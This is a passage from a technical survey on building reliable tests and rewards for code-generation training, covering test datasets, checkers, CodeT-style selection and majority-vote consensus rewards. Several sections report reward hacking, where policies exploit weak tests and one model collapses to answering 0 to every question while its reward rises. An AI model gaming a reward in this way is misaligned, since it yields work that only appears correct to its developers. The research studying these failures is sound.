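One of their examples has a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights. A player can start anywhere and keeps moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the longest walk. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B simulated the walk from every starting square separately. On random heights, nearly every walk ends after a few squares, so the program finished in time. The adversarial generator produced a row that descends all the way, which would take the program about five billion steps, so it ran out of time.

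To measure the effect, they had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems and compared the tests' verdicts with those of the official tests or the contest site. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

| Tests | Precision | Recall | Precision on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
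| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| With random and per-answer inputs | 64.7% | 92.0% | 47.7% |
| With adversarial inputs as well | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

The small inputs alone had lower precision than either older dataset, even though the expected outputs came from human-written programs. Nearly all of the improvement came from the other inputs, which lowered recall by less than one point. Precision is low on the hardest problems partly because the model rarely solves them, so even a small false-positive rate means most accepted programs are wrong.

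For the Codeforces problems, He and colleagues submitted only a sample of the programs, drawn mainly from problems on which the datasets disagreed, which may distort the absolute figures in the table. They ran the official tests themselves for the AtCoder problems and found the same ranking, with a precision of 85.2% for HardTests, 71.1% for TACO and 56.4% for the CodeContests method.

The advantage also depends on who wrote the programs. On human submissions, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO, 79.1% against 81.5%, though its recall was 12 points higher. He and colleagues attribute this to how often wrong programs fail by being too slow, since large adversarial inputs are best at catching slow programs. Slowness accounted for 30.0% of the wrong programs written by models, compared with 14.9% of those written by humans. A developer who evaluates the tests on human submissions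 could therefore misjudge how well they work on the policy's programs.

Model-written inputs still miss many bugs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), inputs by Qwen3-32B exposed 43.8% of known faults overall but only 21.2% of those that made a program too slow. Human experts did much better than the models. Stronger models should narrow the gap. When He and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to write the inputs, precision on the hardest AtCoder problems in that comparison rose from 84.2% to 93.2%.

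### Time limits and tasks with several right answers

A large input only exposes a slow program if there is a time limit. EvalPlus sets the limit from the reference. Its default, which *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) also uses, is

T = max(1 second, 4 × the reference's running time)

A reference solution that takes 0.1 seconds gives a time limit of 1 second, and one that takes 2 seconds gives a limit of 8. An inefficient reference therefore lets inefficient programs pass. A limit that is too tight rejects correct code. This happened to HardTests on a problem about paths in large trees, where its tests caught all three slow programs but also rejected the only correct one.

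Comparing outputs character by character fails when a task has several right answers. If the interval exercise accepted the merged intervals in any order, a program that returned [5,6], [1,3] would be right even if the reference returned [1,3], [5,6]. A *checker*, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable, could sort both lists before comparing them. Other tasks need a checker that examines the answer without comparing it to the reference output. In one contest problem, a program must output any two different numbers in a given range such that one divides the other, and the checker only has to confirm that the pair qualifies.

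In HardTests, 25.4% of the problems needed a special checker. Without one, even trivial tasks can become impossible. For example, one problem asks for a quotient to within a thousandth, but TACO's tests rejected a correct program because it printed a different number of decimal places from the stored answer.

In both HardTests and CodeContests+, a model writes the checkers, so the tests still depend partly on the model's reading of the task. A checker that is too lenient accepts wrong answers however good the reference solution is. But the checker doesn't change during training, and a developer can try it on human programs already known to be right or wrong before relying on it.

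### One reference or several

EvalPlus and Themis take their expected outputs from a single reference solution. This is simple, but any bug in the reference becomes part of the reward. Bugs do occur in human-written programs collected from the web, even in some that passed a contest's tests.

He and colleagues therefore ran up to eight human programs per problem, preferring those from more reliable sources, and accepted the answers if two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. They attempted 32,500 problems. On 6.6% of them, every supposed reference program was wrong, and on another 5.9%, the agreement rule eliminated all the outputs.

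In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule. They wanted to train models to write fast programs and first needed tests that reliably rejected incorrect programs. For each CodeContests problem, a model wrote ten input generators, and each generator produced 15 inputs. They ran up to ten verified human solutions on those inputs and kept a generator's 15 tests only if at least two solutions gave exactly the same outputs on all 15.

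Requiring reference solutions to agree protects against a bug in one of them, but solutions that share a bug can agree on the same wrong output. Suppose 5% of the human solutions to a problem share a bug. Two solutions picked at random both contain it 0.25% of the time, but in a pool of ten, at least two contain it about 8.6% of the time. Requiring most of the pool to agree is therefore safer than accepting an output when any two solutions agree.

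Chambon and colleagues measured the effect of adding their tests, before any further filtering, on 257 problems with many labelled human solutions. The average share of wrong solutions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. By these labels, J fell from about 0.92 to 0.88, so the extra tests made the suite slightly worse overall.

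The labels are part of the difficulty, because a "correct" solution can fail a new test for quite different reasons. Chambon and colleagues inspected some of the problems by hand:

- On one problem, the tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had previously passed and rejected three solutions labelled correct, which really did have bugs.
- On another, the inputs were so large that only 12% of the correct solutions finished in time.
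- On a third, an input broke the task's rules, and the share of correct solutions that passed fell to 48%.

They then removed tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out, or more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer, up to a maximum number of tests per problem. They dropped a problem if more than a quarter of its correct solutions still failed, if fewer than five remained, or if more than 5% of its wrong solutions still passed. This left 3,061 of 3,928 problems.

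When most human solutions share a subtle bug, a test that exposes it looks like a bad test, so the filtering rules delete it. The problems left without new tests may also be the ones whose original tests were weakest. In a sample of 50 problems, ten received no usable new tests, and on four of those ten the original tests accepted more than 5% of wrong solutions, in one case 61%.

### Gains in training

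Better tests have improved training in several comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, keeping everything else the same. They evaluated both resulting models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Pass@10 is the share of problems that at least one of ten attempts solves.

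| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with the older tests made the model slightly worse on the first attempt. The gain in pass@10 over TACO is eight problems out of 105, but the gain in pass@1 over the untrained model is only about one problem. With one run for each set of tests, the pass@1 difference could easily be chance.

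Wang, Liu and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and averaged 15 attempts per LiveCodeBench problem. They say the two runs used the same problems and differed only in the tests. Replacing CodeContests' tests with the new ones raised the share of easy problems solved from 95.8% to 96.5%, medium problems from 78.6% to 81.2%, and hard problems from 32.9% to 34.0%.

Ye and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on TACO problems. All four scored higher on LiveCodeBench when trained with the Themis tests than with the original ones, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Training with the original tests alone raised scores by 2.8 to 8.0 points, so most of the benefit came from having tests at all.

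In one comparison with the opposite result, Chambon and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5 7B model solved 44.2% of LiveCodeBench problems after standard training and 42.6% when they added more correctness tests to the reward. The difference is small and may be noise. The filters described above had also already removed the problems where wrong programs passed most easily, so the extra tests had less to correct.

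These gains look small compared with the differences in precision, which fits the theory of J if the old tests already had a positive J on most problems. The largest gains should come on problems where the old tests had a J near zero or let the policy exploit a gap.

### When no trusted reference exists

Even in contest programming, many tasks lack a usable reference solution. He et al. collected about 47,100 problems and produced tests for 26,600 (56%). The largest group left without tests had no reference solution or an unsuitable input format. References are even harder to find for work on existing software, where the task is often to add behaviour that no program has yet. He et al. leave that setting to future work.

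A model can write the reference instead. He et al. asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a *brute-force* solution, which tries every possibility without regard to speed. Such a program is often easier to get right than an efficient one. It supplied the expected outputs for ten small edge cases. An eleventh test used the largest allowed input and checked only that the program being tested finished in time.

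They compared the brute-force method with AceCoder's, in which the same model writes 20 complete tests and another model's solution is used to filter out the ones it fails. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, the brute-force method accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones, against 32.5% and 2.6% for AceCoder's. J was about 0.80 for the brute-force method and 0.65 for AceCoder's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the brute-force method also used harder inputs.

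Ye and colleagues offer similar evidence from KodCode, a dataset whose problems, solutions and tests all come from models. Its tests were so easy that rewards quickly approached 1 and the policy stopped learning. After easy problems and those with too few tests were filtered out, training brought Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to 17.5% on LiveCodeBench. Replacing the tests with ones from Themis, which takes its expected outputs from the dataset's solutions, raised the score to 19.4%.

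However, a model-written reference can't be trusted in the same way as a human one. Brute force removes mistakes that come from clever algorithms, but not mistakes about what the task means. For the interval exercise, a brute-force program might keep merging overlapping intervals until no two overlap. If the program treats touching intervals as separate, it returns [1,2], [2,3] unchanged, and J is again −1 for a policy that misreads the task the same way. The reference should therefore come from a different model than the policy, and a developer should check it on tasks where human solutions exist.

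Another option is to sample many solutions and trust the answer that most of them give. *rStar-Coder* (2025) does this for new problems that a model has invented, but uses the reference's outputs for problems that come with a trusted solution.

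## Choosing code by agreement among many sampled solutions

When a task has no trusted reference solution, a developer can sample many programs from a model and look for agreement among them. If each input has one right answer, all correct programs behave the same way, while wrong programs can differ from each other in many ways. A large group of programs that behave identically is therefore more likely to be correct than a program whose behavior matches no other.

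The simplest use of this idea involves no training. The model's weights stay fixed, the model writes many programs for a task, and a *selector* picks one of them. (Developers also turn selectors into training rewards, which brings further problems.)

### How CodeT picks a program

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, introduced the selector that most later ones build on or compare themselves with. In CodeT, one model writes both the programs and the tests:

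1. The model writes many programs for the task, usually 100.
2. The same model sees the task again, this time with an empty function body and the beginning of an assertion, and completes it with inputs and expected outputs. On HumanEval this gave up to 500 tests per problem.
3. A computer runs every program on every test and records the results in a pass matrix.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
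5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. The selector returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this *dual execution agreement*, because a program needs support from both the tests and the other programs. They illustrate it with the task of squaring a number:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
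|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program C | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Programs A and B form a group with a score of 2 × 3 = 6. Program C is alone and scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks A or B. A selector that only counted passed tests would have picked C.

With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, CodeT raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests, with 1,000 programs per problem, pass@1 rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. Current models do far better without any selection, but the comparisons within the experiment are still informative. Grouping programs by their outputs and taking the largest group, without the tests' expected outputs, reached 55.1% on HumanEval. The expected outputs therefore added about ten points, although many of them were wrong. *SPARK*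 (2026) ranks programs by CodeT's score and breaks ties by code quality.

The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model. It also assumes that wrong programs are diverse, so that two of them rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance.

A developer can satisfy the first assumption by drawing every sample in a fresh conversation. This doesn't guarantee the second, because separate samples can still contain the same misreading.

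### When the wrong group wins

Suppose the model writes nine programs and 20 tests for the interval exercise. Four programs are correct, and five misread the exercise by treating touching intervals as separate. Twelve tests are correct, but four of them contain no touching intervals and so can't expose the misreading. Eight tests are wrong because their expected outputs are based on the same misreading.

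| | 4 right tests, no touching intervals | 8 right tests, touching intervals | 8 wrong tests, touching intervals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct programs | pass | fail none | fail all | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| 5 programs with the misreading | pass | fail all | fail none | 5 × 12 = 60 |

CodeT picks a wrong program. Most of the tests are right, but both groups pass 12 of them, so the larger group wins. If the five wrong programs had contained unrelated mistakes and split into groups of three and two, the correct group would have won. The two wrong groups would have scored only 36 and 24, even if each had passed 12 tests.

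Sampling more programs makes this failure more certain. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, analysed what happens when the number of programs grows and the tests stay the same. Against a single wrong group, CodeT's choice converges on the correct group if

(share of programs that are correct) × (tests they pass) > (share of programs in the wrong group) × (tests they pass)

and on the wrong group if the inequality points the other way. In the example, the two sides are 4/9 × 12 and 5/9 × 12. If every new program is correct with probability 4/9 and otherwise contains the misreading, CodeT picks the wrong group about 63% of the time with nine programs, 87% with 99, and more than 99.9% with 999.

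Counting passed tests has a different weakness. As the number of wrong programs grows, so does the chance that one of them passes at least as many tests as the correct programs by luck.

Two HumanEval problems from the CodeT experiments show how multiplying the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass can help or hurt. One is to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. The correct group had 61 programs that passed 218 tests. Another group had 30 programs that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 tests. The wrong group would have won on test count alone, but CodeT chose the correct one because its product was larger, 13,298 to 6,780.

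The other problem is to sort a list in an order that depends on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means adding the first and last values, but four programs added up the whole list. They passed 138 tests and scored 552, while three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474. CodeT therefore chose an incorrect program, though counting passed tests alone would have led to a correct one.

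On 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the weaker model code-cushman-001 produced a correct program, but the top group did not contain one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues read these cases and attributed about 20% to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

### Whether programs fail independently

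Engineers relied on a similar assumption long before language models. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the programs' outputs. The vote overrides a wrong output only if most of the other programs get the same input right.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 independently written versions of a program. Each version was very reliable, but they found that several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later researchers traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault and identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an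 important source of shared faults. Voting could still be useful, but less so than the theory had predicted.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with 12 language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. The models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five samples per combination. The problems were of moderate difficulty for models, and each had about 30 tests with expected outputs from human-written solutions. The researchers excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

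If two programs fail F_i and F_j of T tests, and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of tests that both fail is

E = F_i × F_j / T

For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they should share one failure on average. If they share four, that is about 3.6 standard deviations above that average.

On ordinary inputs, the average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above expectation, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size, the average rose to 3.39. Some of this excess would appear even without shared mistakes, because the formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, while in practice difficult inputs make many programs fail for different reasons. Analysing edge cases separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

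Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting survives:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means voting helps as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

| Programs in the vote | All combinations | Same model | Different models |
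|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

CodeT normally draws all its programs from one model, so the "same model" column is the relevant one. In that column, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three didn't help. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Mixing models helped, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone.

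None of the 12 was among the largest frontier models. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but samples from the same model still tended to fail together. Contest problems are also unusually well specified, so misreadings may be more common in ordinary software work.

These results don't translate directly into a failure rate for CodeT, because CodeT only needs wrong programs to pass different sets of tests, even if their mistakes have the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most made the same mistake of considering overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring its layout. CodeT would have split these programs into many small groups. On another problem, many programs used the same slow algorithm and failed on the same large inputs. Those programs would form one big group if the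 generated tests included large inputs. Otherwise, they would pass the same tests as the correct programs, and CodeT would group them together.

### Scoring the same test results differently

Several newer selectors keep CodeT's pass matrix and change how they score it. B4 replaces the product with a probability calculation. For each group, it assumes that exactly those programs are correct. The tests they pass must then be right and all other tests wrong. B4 computes how probable the rest of the matrix would be under that assumption:

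score = B(n1 + 1, e1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, e0 − n0 + β) × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1)

- N and M are the numbers of programs and tests, x is the size of the group, and y is the number of tests it passes.
- e1 is the number of results that the other programs have on the supposedly right tests, and n1 is how many of those results are passes.
- e0 and n0 are the same counts for the supposedly wrong tests.
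- B is the beta function, which here averages over all possible values of an unknown rate.
- α and β express prior beliefs. A large α favours big groups that pass many tests, as CodeT does. A large β makes it unlikely that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The last of these beliefs concerns the probability p00 from CURE's analysis. Chen, Hong and colleagues measured p00 on HumanEval with five models and found it was close to zero for most problems. This supports CodeT's second assumption in the typical case, but not on problems that a model misreads.

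Their worked example adds a fourth program to the matrix from the squaring task, and this program passes only tests 3 and 4. If A and B are correct, the other two programs pass three of their six runs on the right tests and three of their four runs on the wrong ones. With α and β both set to 10, the group of A and B scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times program C's score.

Across 13 combinations of models and benchmarks, B4's pass@1 was on average 6% to 8% higher than CodeT's in relative terms. On problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct, the average gain was 10% to 12%. The largest gain was on the hardest of these problems, from the competition level of the APPS benchmark, where pass@1 rose from 16.0% with CodeT to 24.0% with B4. In other cases, whether B4 beat CodeT could depend on the choice of β. With OpenAI's Codex on hard HumanEval problems, CodeT scored 54.6% and the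 three versions of B4 scored 52.9%, 56.9% and 56.9%.

In the interval example, with the same α and β, B4 still gives the five programs with the misreading a score about 45,000 times that of the correct group. Once B4 has assumed which programs and tests are correct, it treats each pass or fail as independent evidence, so it counts five copies of one mistake as five confirmations. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a misreading can raise p00 and that similar bugs break the independence assumption.

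More exact calculation doesn't help either. B4 treats every program in a group as equally correct. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) instead computed the exact probability that each program is correct under B4's model. With the default settings, this changed no selections in 2,421 comparisons on one archive of pass matrices or in 4,035 on another. Any improvement would have to come from better prior beliefs or new evidence.

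Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, give the tests different weights. Their method sets one test aside, ranks the programs by how many of the other tests they pass, and computes the probability that a program which passes the missing test ranks above one that fails it. If this probability, called the AUC, is above one half, the test agrees with the rest. The weight is

w = max(0, AUC − ½) × p(1 − p)

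where p is the share of programs that pass the test. On average, the weight is proportional to the test's own Youden index, provided that the index is clearly positive on average across all the tests. A second version, ACES-O, adjusts the weights repeatedly and doesn't require this condition.

The comparison used about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives pass@1:

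| Selector | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| Most tests passed | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| CodeT | 78.1% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| ACES, single calculation | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES-O | 84.2% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

Counting passed tests alone beat CodeT on two of the three benchmarks, so factoring in group size doesn't always help. ACES-O did best on all three, though its lead over CodeT on MBPP was only half a point.

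Weighting the tests replaces a vote among programs with a vote among tests, which can still go wrong if enough tests share a misreading. In the interval example, eight tests favour each group, and the single calculation gives them all a weight of zero. With ten wrong tests instead of eight, it would give positive weights to the wrong tests and none to the correct tests that could expose the misreading. The MBPP results fit this pattern. On 52 problems where the average index was zero or negative, ACES-O found a correct program 16 times and the single calculation nine times. On the 14 problems with the worst tests, no selector succeeded more than once.

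### Improving the tests before the vote

CodeT benefits from better tests. CodeGen, an open model from 2022, reached 36.7% on HumanEval with its own tests and 47.7% with tests from code-davinci-002.

Agreement can also improve the tests without a stronger model. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a test's input and setup without an expected output. It then completes the test several times, and the most common completion is kept. This vote raised the share of valid tests by 7% to 19%.

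Their pipeline then filters the tests with a variant of dual execution agreement that scores each group of programs by the number of tests it passes times the square root of the group's size. The filter picks a program from the highest-scoring group and discards every test that program fails. The full pipeline raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the baselines.

The square root keeps large groups of mediocre programs from dominating, but the wrong group still wins in the interval example. The correct group scores 12 × √4 = 24, and the group with the misreading scores 12 × √5 ≈ 26.8, so the filter would keep the eight wrong tests and discard the eight correct ones that contradict them.

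Expected outputs can also come from running generated code, but this can make selection worse. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of expected outputs using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems. Each selection method used five test inputs to choose among 20 programs.

| Source of the expected outputs | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No selection | 33.9% |
| The model's direct prediction (CodeT) | 54.2% |
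| Running generated code | 48.6% |
| Reasoning through pseudocode | 55.9% |
| Vote between generated code and pseudocode | 57.4% |

Pseudocode is an informal outline of a program that the model works through step by step to predict the output. This avoids small coding errors, although the model can still make mistakes in its reasoning. Running generated code did well at predicting outputs alone, but it did worse than CodeT when those outputs were used to choose among programs. Han and colleagues suspect this is because the outputs come from the same kind of code they are used to test. Selection is needed most when most of the generated programs are wrong, but then most of the expected outputs are wrong too, so selection fails.

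### Comparing programs without generated tests

A selector can also group programs without asking a model for any expected outputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a selector that runs all the programs on automatically mutated inputs and groups programs with similar outputs and errors.

Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, search for differences more systematically. Their method has three steps:

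1. It runs each program on the example inputs and outputs in the task description, if there are any, and removes those that fail.
2. It compares the remaining programs using *symbolic execution*, which represents the input as an unknown and uses a logic solver to look for a value on which two programs behave differently. If the solver finds none within a time limit, the programs join the same group.
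3. It returns a program from the largest group.

In one of their examples, two programs for the same problem both passed the public examples, but the solver found that they gave different answers for the list [0, 0, −1]. A small set of generated tests could easily miss that input and leave the programs in the same group.

Cho and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, drawing ten programs per problem. Averaged over the models, the results were as follows:

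| Selector | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Symbolic equivalence | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect selector | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Symbolic equivalence closed slightly more than 40% of the gap between CodeT and a perfect selector on HumanEval+ and slightly less than 40% on LiveCodeBench. It needs no further model calls, but the current version works only for Python functions, and the search can miss differences deep in a program.

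The public examples account for much of this gain. Without them, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench, to slightly below CodeT on both. The number of cases in which most of the largest group was wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. An example from the task's author can correct a misreading that most of the programs share, which better grouping can't do. For the interval exercise, the single example [1,2], [2,3] with output [1,3] would eliminate all five programs with the misreading before any vote.

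## Using agreement among samples as the training reward

A selector such as CodeT does not change the model's weights, so a wrong choice affects only that task. Agreement can also be used in training, through a *consensus reward* that is higher for samples that match the policy's other samples. The policy can increase this reward by getting more tasks right, or simply by giving the same answer more often.

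### Rewarding the majority answer

The best-known version is majority voting, which Wilson and colleagues studied on mathematics problems. It works on questions with a short final answer. Each sample whose answer matches the policy's most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

If most of the samples misread a task in the same way, the vote reinforces the misreading, just as the faulty test did in the interval exercise.

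Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out the average effect for a question with two possible answers and three samples. If p is the probability of one answer, the expected change in its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training pushes the model toward whichever answer to each question is already most likely. The probability of a correct answer rises toward 1 if it starts at 0.6 and falls toward 0 if it starts at 0.4.

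This can still help a lot. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the questions of three mathematics benchmarks, once with majority votes and once with the true answers:

| Benchmark | Before training | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

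The model was tested on the questions it trained on, so the last column may partly reflect memorised answers. The gains in the middle column needed no answers, and they are consistent with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the errors of majority votes on different problems mostly cancel in a single update.

Longer training can undo the gains. According to Ding, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped at first. As training continued, the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, and in the extreme case the model gave the same answer to every problem.

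In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among its samples. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it calculated the correct 68.4 grams and then answered 0. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel before answering 0. Because all the samples agreed, each earned the full reward.

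In this state every advantage is zero, so only the term that holds the policy near a reference model can pull it back.

Not every model collapsed, but in the main comparison by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting worked only for models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse even as its reward rose. A base version of the same Llama model did learn from majority votes after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The success of a consensus reward therefore depends heavily on what the model already knows, which is a problem for tasks that the model does badly.

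### What predicts collapse on questions with short answers

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to predict these failures. Their evidence comes from small models, simulations and multiple-choice questions, and neither covers code.

Ding starts from a result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), where training on 128 problems or fewer was stable but training on 512 or more consistently led the model to exploit the reward. It is odd that more data made training less safe, and analyzing one question at a time can't explain it.

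Ding's explanation is that questions share parameters. In the model, each question i has two possible answers, and its log-odds are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that question alone, v is common to all N questions, and λ is the strength of the common part. A general habit of answering 0 would be part of v. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

(η/N)·F(z_i) + ηλ²·(average of F over all questions)

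where η is the learning rate. The first term makes each question more certain of its own leading answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all the questions together, and it doesn't shrink.

If half of the questions lean each way, the average of F is zero and the second term has no effect at first. But random variation in the samples soon tilts v slightly toward one answer. While most questions are undecided, the tilt makes itself larger. Once the leading answers have a probability above about 0.79, it dies away. With more questions, each one stays undecided for longer, so the tilt has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely when the number of questions exceeds roughly

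N_c = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(0.096 / F_0))

where F_0 is the initial value of F for the leading answer, 0.096 is the largest value F can take, and Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations.

For example, if λ is 0.1 and the leading answers start with a probability of 0.62, F_0 is about 0.058 and N_c is a little over 500, compared with 536 in the simulations. Doubling λ cuts N_c to about a quarter. In simulated runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers. The batch size made little difference, so a larger batch does little to prevent this kind of collapse.

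Ding tested the explanation on a real network by training a small Transformer to judge whether three digits have a larger sum than three others. A version whose structure cancels any push common to all inputs never collapsed. When Ding added a common push back in, runs began to collapse, and nearly all did when the push was strong enough. The ordinary version collapsed more often when there were more training problems and when its initial answers were less certain.

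Predicting individual outcomes was harder. Forecasts made from the untrained network ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but they were correct in only 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. One confident network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across questions stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but the network learned another rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

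Training can also settle on a wrong answer to a single question without any general collapse. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, using three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option academic questions. They call a question *locked in* when one option reaches a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other option later became the most probable on any of them.

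The winner is often settled long before that, by chance differences among the first few groups of samples. For two close leading options, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

P(Y > (g + b) / (s√η))

- Y is a standard normal random variable.
- g is the initial gap between the two options' logits, the raw scores that determine their probabilities.
- η is the effective step size, and s is the amount of noise that the sampled votes add.
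- b is a shift that arises because updates to the other options also move the two leaders. If b is negative and larger in size than g, the runner-up becomes the favourite.

A developer can calculate all of these before training. Hwang and colleagues used the same quantities to run simulations before training, and these predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes. When the model trained on one question alone, the initial leader won 83% of the time. When it trained on 64 questions together, the questions influenced one another enough to change many of the results, and the initial leader won only 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%.

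This makes the initial majority a less reliable predictor of the final one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading option was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so it sometimes helps when the runner-up overtakes the leader. Hwang and colleagues suggest identifying the questions whose final majority is uncertain before training and using human labels on those.

### Comparing programs by their outputs

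Majority voting doesn't transfer directly to code, because two correct programs can have completely different text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, compare what the programs do instead. Their *probe consensus reward* works as follows:

1. Before training, the model reads each task and writes ten inputs, called probes, without expected outputs. It writes them one at a time and has to make each one different in structure from the earlier ones. The example inputs in the task description serve as further probes.
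2. During training, the policy writes 16 programs for the task, and a computer runs each program on every probe.
3. For each probe, the most common output becomes the majority output. If several outputs tie, they all count. Programs that crash or run out of time on a probe get no credit for it and have no vote.
4. A program's score is the share of probes on which it gave a majority output.

Leaving out the expected outputs removes the most common kind of error in generated tests, but not misreadings that the programs share. Suppose two of ten probes for the interval exercise contain touching intervals, and five of eight programs treat such intervals as separate. Those five programs score 1.0 and the three correct ones score 0.8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even this small difference produces the same advantages as the faulty test did, +0.77 for the programs with the misreading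 and −1.29 for the correct ones.

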